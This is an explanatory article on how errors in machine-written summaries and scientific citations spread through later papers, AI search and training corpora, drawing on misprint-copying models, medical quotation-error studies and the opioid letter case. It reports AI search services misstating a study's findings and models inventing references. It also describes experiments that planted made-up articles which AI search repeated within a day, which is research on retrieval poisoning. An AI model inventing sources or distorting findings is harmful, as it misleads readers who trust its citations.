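# How Errors in Machine-Written Summaries Spread into Later Model Training and Public Understanding

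## What a summary error is and where it can go

A summary error is a statement in a summary that its source does not support, or an omission that changes the source's meaning. People have always made such errors. Software now writes summaries too, for search results, news sites and research papers, and other people and programs use those summaries as raw material, so an error can spread far beyond the summary where it first appeared. Citation researchers have traced mistakes from one scientific paper to the next for decades, and newer research studies how errors spread through AI systems that learn from text or search through it.

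Suppose a study finds that patients on a hospital ward who wore earplugs at night slept 25 minutes longer than patients who did not. A program summarizes the study as "Wearing earplugs at night added 25 minutes of sleep." The summary omits that the study was of hospital patients, which matters because wards are noisy at night and most bedrooms are not. A health website whose editor read only the summary prints it in an article about insomnia. A few days later, someone who sleeps badly at home asks a search assistant what might help, and the assistant quotes the article and links to it. The following year, a company trains a new AI model on a few billion web pages, including the article. When someone asks that model about earplugs, it may answer that they add 25 minutes of sleep, without a link.

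Only the summarizing program made a fresh error, one that a writer, human or machine, makes for the first time. Every later error is a copied error, taken from an earlier text. The editor faithfully reproduced the summary and the assistant did the same with the article, so anyone who checks the assistant's answer against the linked page will find nothing wrong. How common a wrong claim becomes depends on the rates of both fresh and copied errors.

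### Kinds of summary error

There are other ways to get the earplug study wrong:

| Kind of error | What the summary might read |
|---|---|
| Omitted qualifier | "Wearing earplugs at night added 25 minutes of sleep." |
| Broadened claim | "Earplugs improve sleep for people of all ages, at home or away." |
| Altered detail | "Hospital patients who wore earplugs slept 52 minutes longer." |
| Unsupported addition | "Hospital patients who wore earplugs slept 25 minutes longer and went home sooner." |
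| Invented source | "A 2021 trial in Oslo confirmed the result" (no such trial took place). |

An omitted qualifier lets the reader assume the wrong scope, while a broadened claim states the wrong scope outright. An omission can easily lead to a broadened claim, because the next writer sees no mention of hospitals and may well write that the claim applies to everyone.

Omissions are hard to judge because every summary leaves things out. A summary of the earplug study can omit the hospital's name without changing the meaning, but not the fact that the study took place in a hospital. Automatic checks can miss this difference. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a small model that scores how closely the facts in two texts agree. Human experts had rated one summary of a football story 5 out of 5 for consistency, but the model gave it only 0.45 because it left out details from the article. The model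 gave 0.89 to another football summary that experts had rated 2 out of 5, which had the right names but made a false claim about a player and drugs.

That false claim kept the names but got the relation between them wrong. Researchers who grade summaries have finer categories for such errors. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) separates entity errors (a wrong name, number or main subject) from relation errors (a wrong verb, preposition or adjective that distorts how the entities relate). *Where did you get that?* (2025) adds circumstance errors, such as a wrong time or place. All of these belong under altered details in the table. Both papers also label statements with no basis in the source "out of article"; these are unsupported additions. Both schemes start from a sentence in the summary and look for its support in the source,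 so they are better suited to catching wrong statements than omissions.

An altered detail can reverse a finding while every number stays correct. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes a case noticed by the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public. Google's AI search told users that abortion patients faced four times the risk of an infection and 2.4 times the risk of heavy bleeding after birth. The study behind the answer had found those risks in women who decided against an abortion.

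A model may cite a work that nobody ever published, or it may cite a real paper with the wrong authors, title or year. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats these as separate failures. Below, the first is usually called a nonexistent reference and the second a miscitation. Miscitation also covers a correct reference attached to a claim that the cited work does not support.

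### Language models, training corpora, retrieval and citation indexes

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it and repeats. Chatbots and summarizers both work this way. The probabilities come from billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the model predicts real text well. This procedure does not include looking up facts. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces nonexistent references to this procedure, explaining that because references follow a rigid format, a model can combine real author names, a plausible title and a prestigious conference into a reference that looks genuine but matches no real paper.

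The training corpus is the text a language model learns from. Web pages usually make up much of it, along with books, computer code and research papers. One open corpus, Dolma, contains tens of millions of scholarly papers that were used to train a model named OLMo, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in scientific publishing. After training, the model no longer has the documents, only the parameters they helped to set. The corpus also ends at a cutoff date. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists each model's cutoff and warns that answers about later events may be inaccurate.

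Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question so that a model can base its answer on them, without changing the model's parameters. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines AI search services that rewrite the user's question as a search query, fetch candidate pages, rank them for relevance and credibility, and pass the best passages to a language model, which writes an answer with citations.

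A citation index is a database of which papers cite which. It collects the reference lists of research papers so that a user can look up one paper and see the later papers that cite it, with their dates. OpenAlex is a large citation index.

### Three routes out of a published error

A published error reaches readers as soon as they open the page, and AI search is quickly putting machine-written answers in front of more people. Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same 12,000 queries through Google in 2024 and again in 2025, simulating searches from 243 countries. AI-written answers appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025, and in the United States the share of queries that got one rose from 42% to 67%. In a 2025 Pew analysis that Aral and colleagues cite, Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not cause this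 difference, since Google may show them mostly for questions that need no click. Although users seldom click, references still affect their trust. In a large experiment, people trusted AI search results more when they came with references, even when the references were wrong or made up.

People who see an error may not believe it, and the evidence on belief is more mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, drifted toward the errors of AI models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, the forecasts moved toward the truth and showed no detectable extra shift toward the models. However, Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

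A publisher can't take back an error that people have already read. The health website can correct its earplug article, but only readers who return to the article will see the correction. By then, one of them may have repeated the claim in a newsletter that the website's editor will never see.

Retrieval can carry an error within a day to people who never visit the page. Liu and colleagues posted articles about a made-up concept on public websites where anyone can open an account. Eight of ten AI search services cited the articles within seven days, the fastest after 24 hours. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist, Germain, describes a cruder test. An article on a personal website ranked technology reporters by skill at competitive hot dog eating and put Germain first. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. Both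 tests used subjects that nothing else on the web covered. An error about earplugs would have to compete with accurate pages, so it might take longer to appear in answers or never appear.

Some of the pages that these services cite are machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% of them. Detectors make mistakes, so this figure is an estimate of how much generated text the services take in. It doesn't measure how much of that text is false, because a machine-written page can be accurate. Recirculation is the return of generated text as input to later writing without any retraining.

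Fast retrieval also helps with correction. Google gives site owners a tool that removes a page from its search results within a day, for about six months. To make the removal permanent, the owner has to change or delete the page, put it behind a password, or add a "noindex" tag, which keeps it out of Google's results. An owner who only fixes the sentence has to wait for Google to revisit the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Recrawls URLs At Different Rates* quotes Google's John Mueller as saying that visits range from several times a day to once every few months. The tool works only on the owner's own site, so a blog that copied the earplug line stays in the results.

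Errors spread more slowly through training, and so do corrections. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026 as the end of the training data and rules out retirement before September 2027. An error that went online in May 2026 could be in that model, but a correction that went online in July could not. Unless Anthropic updates the model, it will keep what it learned until it is retired.

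A correction may never enter the corpus, even if it is published years before the cutoff. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) checked public training datasets against official corrections. The European Union publishes notices that correct mistakes in its laws, but in one dataset of EU law, 1,989 of the 2,082 passages that Gracia could test (95.5%) still had the mistake. A corpus of research papers, peS2o, contained about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted, and for 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. People made these errors, but errors in machine-written summaries would probably persist in the same way.

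It is harder to establish whether such errors pass from the corpus into a model's answers. Gracia asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages in EU law, without giving them documents to consult. When a model chose one version, it chose the wrong one 45% of the time, which is close to chance. One model had extra training on legal texts, including the uncorrected EU dataset, but it preferred the wrong wording no more often than the same model without that training. Wang and colleagues report a similar gap in the evidence on scientific publishing, where nobody has yet traced a particular AI-assisted paper through a known corpus and a named later model to another paper.

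Retrieval can sometimes compensate for errors a model learned in training. Gracia showed the five models the wrong and corrected passages together. Without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose it 99 to 100% of the time. The test was easy because the label nearly gave away the answer, but it suggests that an old error in the parameters does little harm when the model is also shown a clearly marked correction.

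### Why citation research helps, and where the comparison stops

Most repeated claims leave no record of how they spread. Someone who reads that earplugs add 25 minutes of sleep and passes it on rarely notes the claim's source or date. A scientific paper, however, has a date and must list its sources, and citation indexes store those lists in a form that researchers can count.

Gracia's work on retracted papers shows how citation records help trace where a bad result goes. Gracia tried to count the papers in peS2o that cite retracted work but could not, because the corpus keeps almost no reference lists (3 of the 3,001 papers checked had one). OpenAlex does keep citation links. Gracia found 397 of 400 randomly drawn retracted papers there, and 212 of them (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The count does not show how many later authors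 relied on the bad result and how many cited it for some other reason. Gracia tried to find out by reading the citing papers, but the reading failed its accuracy check.

The main limit of comparing human and machine writers is that matching errors are weaker evidence of copying when machines make them. When two human authors make the same odd mistake, probably one copied it from the other or both copied it from a common source. But two websites that use the same language model can publish the same mistake independently, because the model can make it twice. Counting these matching errors as copies overestimates the amount of copying.

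Using models from different companies only partly removes the problem. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for computer code, and all five invented the same 104 names of software packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers install by name. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Part of that overlap would arise because some wrong options are more tempting, but the more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. In forecasting, Spiro measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies (all since superseded),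 compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

One possible reason is that the companies train on much of the same text. If so, some of these shared mistakes are copied errors that came from a page in several companies' training data, but the models' answers alone aren't enough to tell which ones.

Agreement between models is still somewhat informative. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models from seven providers and found that keeping only references that several models gave, or that came up repeatedly for the same prompt, lowered the share of invented ones. Invented references seem to vary more between answers than real ones do. Two papers with the same nonexistent reference are therefore probably better evidence of copying than two summaries that both omit the words "in hospital patients".

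## Copied misprints in scientific reference lists

A reference in a physics paper is little more than the authors' names, the journal, a volume number, a first page and a year. One wrong digit makes it a miscitation. Only one version is correct, so identifying an error doesn't take the judgment needed to decide whether a summary that leaves out a qualifier is wrong. Citation indexes usually store the wrong digits. In late 2002 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used those digits to estimate how many authors take a reference from the original paper and how many copy it from another paper's list.

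### One paper and its misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined references to a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations in the Institute for Scientific Information's database. They needed a famous paper because misprints are rare, and a paper with 50 citations might have only two or three. They found 196 references with a misprint in the volume, page or year, but only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

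The correct reference is to volume 6, page 1181. Authors who mistype the page number independently should mostly make different errors, such as 1811 or 1184. If 78 authors give the same wrong page, most of them probably copied it from each other.

Of the 196 references with misprints, 45 were the first to contain their particular misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted the other 151 as copies because they repeat an earlier misprint. They assumed that the 45 authors who introduced a misprint, 23% of the 196, had all worked from the original paper. The true share who did so could be lower, because an author can also introduce a new misprint while copying a reference.

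This count covers only authors whose references were wrong. Copying a correct reference leaves no evidence, so estimating how many authors did so requires a model.

### The model, step by step

In the model, each new author who cites the paper does the following:

1. The author comes across the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original.
2. With probability R, the author takes the details from the original or another trusted source, such as a well-kept database. With probability 1 − R, the author copies the reference as it stands.
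3. Either way, the author adds a new misprint with probability M.

R is the source-checking share and M is the rate of fresh errors. Now suppose that a share w of the references so far is wrong. The next reference can be wrong because its author makes a fresh misprint, which has probability M. It can also be wrong because the author makes no fresh misprint (probability 1 − M) but copies (1 − R) from a reference that was already wrong (w). The total probability is

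M + (1 − M)(1 − R)w

When this is larger than w, each new reference tends to push the share wrong up, and when it is smaller, each new reference tends to pull the share down. The share settles where the two are equal:

w = M + (1 − M)(1 − R)w

Collecting the terms in w gives the steady state:

**w = M / (R + M − RM)**

R is still unknown, but the misprints provide a way to find it. Every fresh misprint in the model differs from all earlier ones, so after N citations there should be about NM distinct misprints. Call that number D. The total number of misprinted references, T, is Nw. Dividing one by the other removes N:

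D/T = M/w = R + M − RM

Because M is small, D/T is only slightly larger than R. For the 1973 paper, M is 45/4,300, or about 0.0105, and D/T is 45/196, or about 0.2296. R is therefore (0.2296 − 0.0105)/(1 − 0.0105), or about 0.22.

The simple count therefore gives nearly the right answer even though it rests on a doubtful assumption about the 45 originators. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) explain why without the equations in *Theory of citing*. A misprint makes it possible to identify copies of a reference. The 45 misprints were copied 151 times, an average of about 3.4 copies each. People who copy a reference don't know whether it is right, so a correct reference should have about 3.4 copies too. For every 4.4 references, then, one is taken from the original and 3.4 are copied, so the share taken from the original is again 23%.

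### Why more references are wrong than authors make errors

When M, the rate of fresh misprints, is much smaller than R, the share of references that are wrong settles close to M/R. Authors citing the 1973 paper made a fresh misprint about 1% of the time, but 4.6% of the references to it were wrong.

If authors make typing errors at the same rate M, the formula puts the share of wrong references at 1% when every author checks the source, 2.1% when half do and 9.6% when one in ten does. Halving M would reduce errors about as much as doubling R.

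The formula describes the long run, which can be very long. The first reference in the model is correct, since it is the paper itself, so early copiers mostly copy correct details. Starting from there, the share wrong after N citations is

(M/x)(1 − 1/Nˣ), where x = R + M − RM

When Simkin and Roychowdhury fitted this version to the 1973 paper, R fell from 0.22 to 0.17. At that value, the share of wrong references would eventually reach about 5.9%, but it had not done so after 4,300 citations. If nobody ever checked, every reference would eventually be wrong, but after 4,300 citations only about 8% would be. A new claim can therefore appear mostly free of errors even when almost nobody is checking it. When R is small, T/D grows with the number of citations, so the simple count can make a more-cited paper look less carefully checked than it is.

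The 1/R result holds even if copiers add no misprints of their own. In a variant of the model, they paste the reference, so all new misprints come from authors who use the original. D/T then equals R exactly. There are fewer new misprints, but each still appears in an average of 1/R references.

### Twelve papers, and a whole journal

The first study rested on a single paper. In a 2005 follow-up, Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, applied the same method to twelve well-known physics papers, including the original one. The results varied widely, as these four show:

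| Cited paper | Citations | Misprinted | Distinct misprints | M | D/T | R (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless, 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 1.0% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Bak and Tang, 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Feigenbaum, 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 1.3% | 0.58 | 0.49 |

For the last column, they ran the model a million times for each of ten values of R and counted how often it produced exactly the observed number of misprints. If R is the same for all twelve papers, its median estimate is 18%, and there is a 95% probability that it is below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations.

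That range depends on R being the same for every paper. Data for the Feigenbaum paper alone suggest that about half of its citations were copied. Luck can produce large differences, since a misprint that appears early may be copied many times or never, and in a statistical test the twelve results were compatible with R = 0.2 throughout. But twelve papers are too few to rule out moderate differences in R. M clearly varied, since the Bak and Tang reference has a two-digit volume and a five-digit page number, which left more digits for authors to get wrong.

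Simkin and Roychowdhury got a much larger sample from a mistake in their own later work. They had used a dataset of citations to the journal *Physical Review D* that appeared to cover 24,295 papers. They later explained that 5,735 of these were misprinted references that the dataset had counted as separate works. Together the misprints had 17,382 citations, about 5% of the total, so each distinct misprint appeared three times on average and D/T was 0.33. A ratio above 0.2 makes sense here, because most papers in a journal are not famous and more of their citers find them directly instead of through a reference list. Allowing for that, the model with R = 0.2 predicts that about 33% of citers of this journal's papers used the original.

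A few misprints account for most of the repetition. The number of misprints that appear K times follows a power law, falling roughly as 1/K², so for every four misprints that appear five times, about one appears ten times. The model produces a similar pattern, with an exponent of about 2.3 for the 1973 paper. A misprint already in ten reference lists is ten times as likely to be copied next as one in a single list. No wrong page number is more convincing than another, so a misprint can become common just by appearing early and being copied by chance.

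The estimates of R use the total number of misprints rather than the exponent, because the exponent changes little with R. When R doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the exponent rises only from about 2.1 to 2.3, while the total number of misprints roughly halves in the long run.

### Database errors

Stegmann (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list message named after the paper, identified the misprint that appeared 78 times as page "118", which is 1181 without the last digit. Stegmann, who worked at a medical library in Berlin, looked up five of the citing papers. Two had the wrong page, but the other three had the right one, so in those cases the error was in ISI's database. In a reply, also titled *Read before you cite!*, the statistician Burrell (2002) objected that fitting a model to data is not enough, and that researchers must also examine and explain outliers.

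Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, described how the index could create such an illusion. It groups variants of a reference under one heading. Garfield (2007) wrote in *A mathematical theory of citing* that if the heading is a wrong variant, all the papers in the group seem to have made the same mistake. Finding out whether they did requires looking at the citing papers themselves.

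By then, Simkin and Roychowdhury had checked the citing papers for 88 references that ISI listed with misprints. The papers had the same misprint in 72 cases and the correct reference in 16 (18%). They considered this error rate tolerable, which is reasonable if database errors are spread evenly across misprints. Stegmann's tiny sample suggests that the errors may be concentrated in the page 118 misprint, for which they gave no separate figure. But even if all 78 instances of that misprint were database errors, the remaining 44 distinct misprints would put D/T at 0.37, and most authors would still be copying.

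Other papers show that a database can badly distort the count of misprints. Specht (2010), in *Citation mutation, revisited*, tracked misprints in citations of a 1970 paper by Laemmli that starts on page 680. ISI listed the page as 685 fewer than five times a year in the early 1990s and about 600 times a year by 2010. Most of the citing papers that ISI listed with this error did not contain it.

### The same slip made twice

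Some misprints are easier to make than others, so two authors can make the same one without copying. In the 2007 discussion that Garfield joined, Burrell objected that "elementary, yet crucial, arithmetic mistakes" had led Simkin and Roychowdhury to treat copying as the only explanation. Burrell did not specify the mistakes, but the first paper does contain an elementary arithmetic mistake. It gives 10,000 as the number of ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number, but there are only 36, because each of the four digits can become any of nine others.

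The follow-up study has a better test of whether coincidence could explain the repeated misprint. About two-thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips: one wrong digit, one missing or extra digit, or two adjacent digits swapped. There are more than fifty ways to make such a slip in a typical reference. If each were equally likely, a given slip should account for about 4 of the 196 misprints, not the 78 observed. For coincidence alone to explain the 78, about 40% of all authors who made an error would have had to make the same one independently, which Simkin and Roychowdhury considered extremely unlikely.

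This rules out coincidence as an explanation for the most common misprint, but not for misprints that appear two or three times. As a rough correction, if 30 of the 45 distinct misprints came from a pool of 50 equally likely slips, it would take about 45 independent slips to produce them, because some would coincide. Adding the other 15 misprints gives about 60 fresh errors, and R rises from 0.23 to 0.31. R would rise further because some slips are much more likely than others. According to The Scientist's *Mutations of citations*, the most common misprints of Laemmli's page 680 were 608, 630 and 681.

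Looking at which papers share an error can help distinguish copying from coincidence. Specht found the incorrect page number 681 in papers from unrelated fields, as one would expect from independent typing errors. The incorrect page number 777 appeared only in a few articles on closely related topics that also cited one another, so their authors had probably copied it.

Wrong titles are also hard to explain as typing errors. An influential psychology editorial cited a 1979 paper under the wrong title, "An introduction to the file drawer problem", and 21 later papers gave the same wrong title, according to Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*. E. O. Wilson's book *Sociobiology* also misquoted a title. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an essay on Gwern.net, describes a 1983 check of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the misquoted work. Only 23% repeated Wilson's error,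 but the other 77% could have copied the correct title from another paper without checking the original.

Some authors copy misprints from their own earlier papers. Of the repeated misprints in references to the 1973 paper, 39 came from papers that shared an author with an earlier paper containing the same misprint. Counting a misprint only once when it recurs in papers with a shared author raises D/T from 23% to 29%.

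Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, reduced the problem of coincidence by looking only at references with both the wrong volume and the wrong page. They studied the two most-cited papers in the world, Laemmli's and a 1951 paper by Lowry and colleagues on measuring protein. References to Lowry's paper contained 665 of these double errors, of 370 kinds. In eight of the ten largest groups that shared a double error, at least one paper cited another in the same group, which is a likely route for copying the error. The 13 papers in one of the other two groups shared at least one author and repeated the same wrong volume and page from 1999 to 2007.

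Liang and Zhong did not estimate R, but dividing kinds by cases gives 0.56 for Lowry's paper and 0.49 for Laemmli's (225 kinds in 463 cases). Using all the errors in citations of Laemmli's paper, including single ones, the ratio would be 559/16,622, or 3%. Copying alone is unlikely to explain such a low ratio, because it also includes easy slips and database errors like page 685.

The double errors therefore point to more checking than Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated. Their own data could be stretched to support this, since leaving out page 118 altogether and allowing for coincidences would bring R for the 1973 paper to about a half. A physicist quoted in *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, also thought 20% was too low and suggested 50%. For famous papers of that period, a plausible range for R is from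 a fifth to a half, which means each new misprint would eventually appear in two to five references. The precise figure of 20% is doubtful, but the data are hard to explain without a great deal of copying.

### Copying a reference and reading the paper

The press reported the study as a finding about reading. In the New Scientist article *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, Muir (2002) wrote that most scientists who cite a paper "do not bother to read the original." The study's abstract made nearly the same claim, but a footnote defined a "reader" as anyone who had at least consulted a trusted source for the reference. By that definition, an author who took the details from a good database without opening the paper would count as a reader, while one who studied the paper but copied the page number from a colleague's list would not.

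Garfield raised the second case, that researchers may use a review article to quickly look up the details of a paper they once read and now need to cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury had argued that this was rare because, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as writing one out from the original, so an author with the paper at hand had little reason to copy. They also argued that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the mistake. Neither argument applies to an author who read the paper years ago and no longer has it at hand.

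Simkin and Roychowdhury later conceded in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that they could not rigorously prove that copiers had not read the paper. They kept the term "non-reader" anyway, appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. That is a weak defence, because it is also a simple explanation that someone read the paper, forgot the page number and copied the reference. Surveys don't settle the matter either. In a 2018 survey described by Mindwise, more than three-quarters of authors admitted to reading only parts of papers they cited, but this doesn't show where they got their references.

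Misprints can therefore show where an author got a reference, but not what the author knew about the paper. An author who copies a wrong page number spreads it whether or not they know the paper well. This knowledge matters more for errors about a paper's findings, which an author who has read the paper has some chance of noticing.

The method is also becoming harder to use. Reference managers, programs that fetch a paper's details from a database, can hide copying. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* points out that an author can find a paper in someone else's reference list, never open it and still cite it without a misprint. Specht found that the 681 misprint fell from about 20 cases a year in the 1990s to fewer than 10 in the following decade, possibly because more authors used such software. To detect copying in newer papers, researchers increasingly have to check authors' claims about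 a cited work against the work itself.

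## Claims that changed as papers repeated them

An author can write a reference correctly and still misstate the paper's findings. Medical researchers have been comparing citing papers' statements with their sources since the 1980s. They call a mismatch a quotation error, whether the citing paper quotes the source or paraphrases it.

### How often a citation misstates its source

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations in medical papers are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors occur in 8.0% of quotations and minor errors in 7.8%. The rates have not improved since the research began.

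Major and minor errors have no universal definition, so Baethge and Jergas kept each study's own classification. An error usually counts as major when the source does not support the claim at all. One early study describes a paper which stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error gets a fact wrong without undermining the claim. In an example from the same study, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

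Most of the studies had two people judge each quotation independently. Agreement averaged 0.73 in the seven that reported it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but raters still disagreed about some quotations, and they could class an omitted qualifier either way. Raters also disagreed when they used finer categories. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted wrong citations into nine kinds, including overgeneralization, and their annotators' agreement was 0.76 on one small sample and 0.63 on another.

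The 16.9% total also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source. These make up about 5% of quotations in the studies that counted them, and some state the finding correctly, so not all of the 16.9% are summary errors. On the other hand, many studies recorded only the first error in each quotation. Results also varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. In psychology, a check of 3,347 claims in leading journals found that about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited work.

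Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the medical rate at 25.4%. The rate dropped because the method changed. Papers often cite the same reference more than once, and some studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, which inflates the rate. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this in the 28 older studies, the rate fell to 17.0%, almost exactly the new figure.

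In the misprint model, 16.9% is closer to the share wrong (w) than to the rate of fresh errors (M), because the raters counted both fresh and copied errors. Researchers have to follow one claim through many papers to separate the two.

### A letter about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter gave no doses and no information about the patients after they went home.

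*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 papers that had cited the 1980 letter by March 2017. Eleven other letters that the same journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each paper portrayed the letter. Of the 608 papers, 439 (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who take opioids rarely become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital.

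At least 322 papers (53%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning that its patients were in hospital, because 439 and 491 add up to 930, which is 322 more than the number of papers. Neither figure alone is a count of errors, since the letter did conclude that addiction was rare, and a paper that cites it for another purpose may not need to mention the hospital. Like the summary of the earplug study, these 322 papers left out a qualifier. The omission matters more here because doctors came to prescribe opioids for long-term conditions such as bad backs and arthritis, and records of hospital stays give little information about that use.

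Some authors broadened the claim. A 1998 paper quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction." Later writers also described the letter in grander terms, first as an "extensive study" and then as a "landmark" one, according to Slate's *Bad Footnotes Can Be Deadly* (2017).

It is hard to tell how many of these authors copied the omission from another paper. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", also leaves out the hospital, so anyone who saw only the title in a reference list could make the error on their own. Authors who did rely on another paper often hide it. Slate describes a common habit of taking a fact from a secondary source and citing the original without opening it.

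Larger datasets contain some evidence of copying. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim from the same original. In each pair, one paper also cited an intermediary that cited the original. A language model trained for the task scored how closely each paper's sentence matched the original claim, from 1 (a completely different claim) to 5 (an identical one). The papers that also cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and lower still when the intermediary's own match was poor.

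An effect of 0.06 on this scale is small, though it may be an underestimate, because authors who used an intermediary without citing it would have been counted in the comparison group. The link with the intermediary's score is weaker evidence, since a finding that is hard to paraphrase would lower both scores without any copying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure resemblance, not error.

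### How 242 papers produced 220,553 supporting paths

A claim can also change as papers repeat it, even when each paper cites its source. The best-known study of this is Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a progressive muscle disease with no effective treatment. Many specialists thought that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres.

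Greenberg searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for every English-language paper that might discuss beta amyloid or two closely related molecules in muscle disease. Of the 766 papers found, 242 contained statements about these molecules in inclusion body myositis. Greenberg extracted each statement and the citations given for it, and recorded whether each paper had its own data, reviewed the disease, described an animal or cell model, or did something else. Greenberg classified 636 of the 675 citations as supportive of the belief, 18 as neutral and 21 as critical.

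Greenberg traced 220,553 supporting paths and 28 critical ones through these citations. A path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which may cite a third, and so on. Paths multiply quickly because every new citation connects to all the chains that already lead out of the cited paper. Suppose a review cites four papers with data and 20 later papers cite the review. Each of these 24 citations is a path, and each of the 20 later papers also has a two-step path to each of the four, which adds 80 paths for a total of 104. If every new paper cited all earlier ones, n papers would produce 2ⁿ − n − 1 paths, so 18 papers would be enough to produce 262,125.

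The number of paths therefore measures how densely the papers cite one another, and it can grow without new evidence. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supporting paths 777-fold. The experimental support that this literature treated as authoritative came from four papers, all by one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data.

### Bias, amplification and invention

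Greenberg groups the distortions in the network under three headings. **Citation bias** is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Four papers had data supporting the belief, and six had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each.

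This ratio of more than twenty to one is extreme. *Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) describes a review of 52 studies across the sciences, which found that papers whose positive conclusions supported the investigators' hypothesis were cited 2.7 times as often as others. Two of the six critical papers came from the laboratory that had written the four supportive ones, so the neglect was not a matter of avoiding a rival group. One of those two papers reported that beta amyloid also came from immune cells invading the muscle, in this disease and in other inflammatory muscle diseases. The laboratory's researchers never cited that finding again, although they made 104 citations to other papers with data on beta amyloid.

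In the misprint model, authors come across earlier references at random. But citation bias makes them more likely to come across references that support one version of a claim, and an author who finds papers through other papers' reference lists may never learn that contrary data exist.

**Amplification** happens when support for a claim grows through citations to papers that have no data on it. Authors often cite a review because it is convenient, and other authors then cite them. In this network, 63% of all citation paths ran through a single review, compared with 2% for a randomly chosen paper, and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group. Those reviews led mostly to the supportive data, so an author who checked their sources would still have seen mainly one side.

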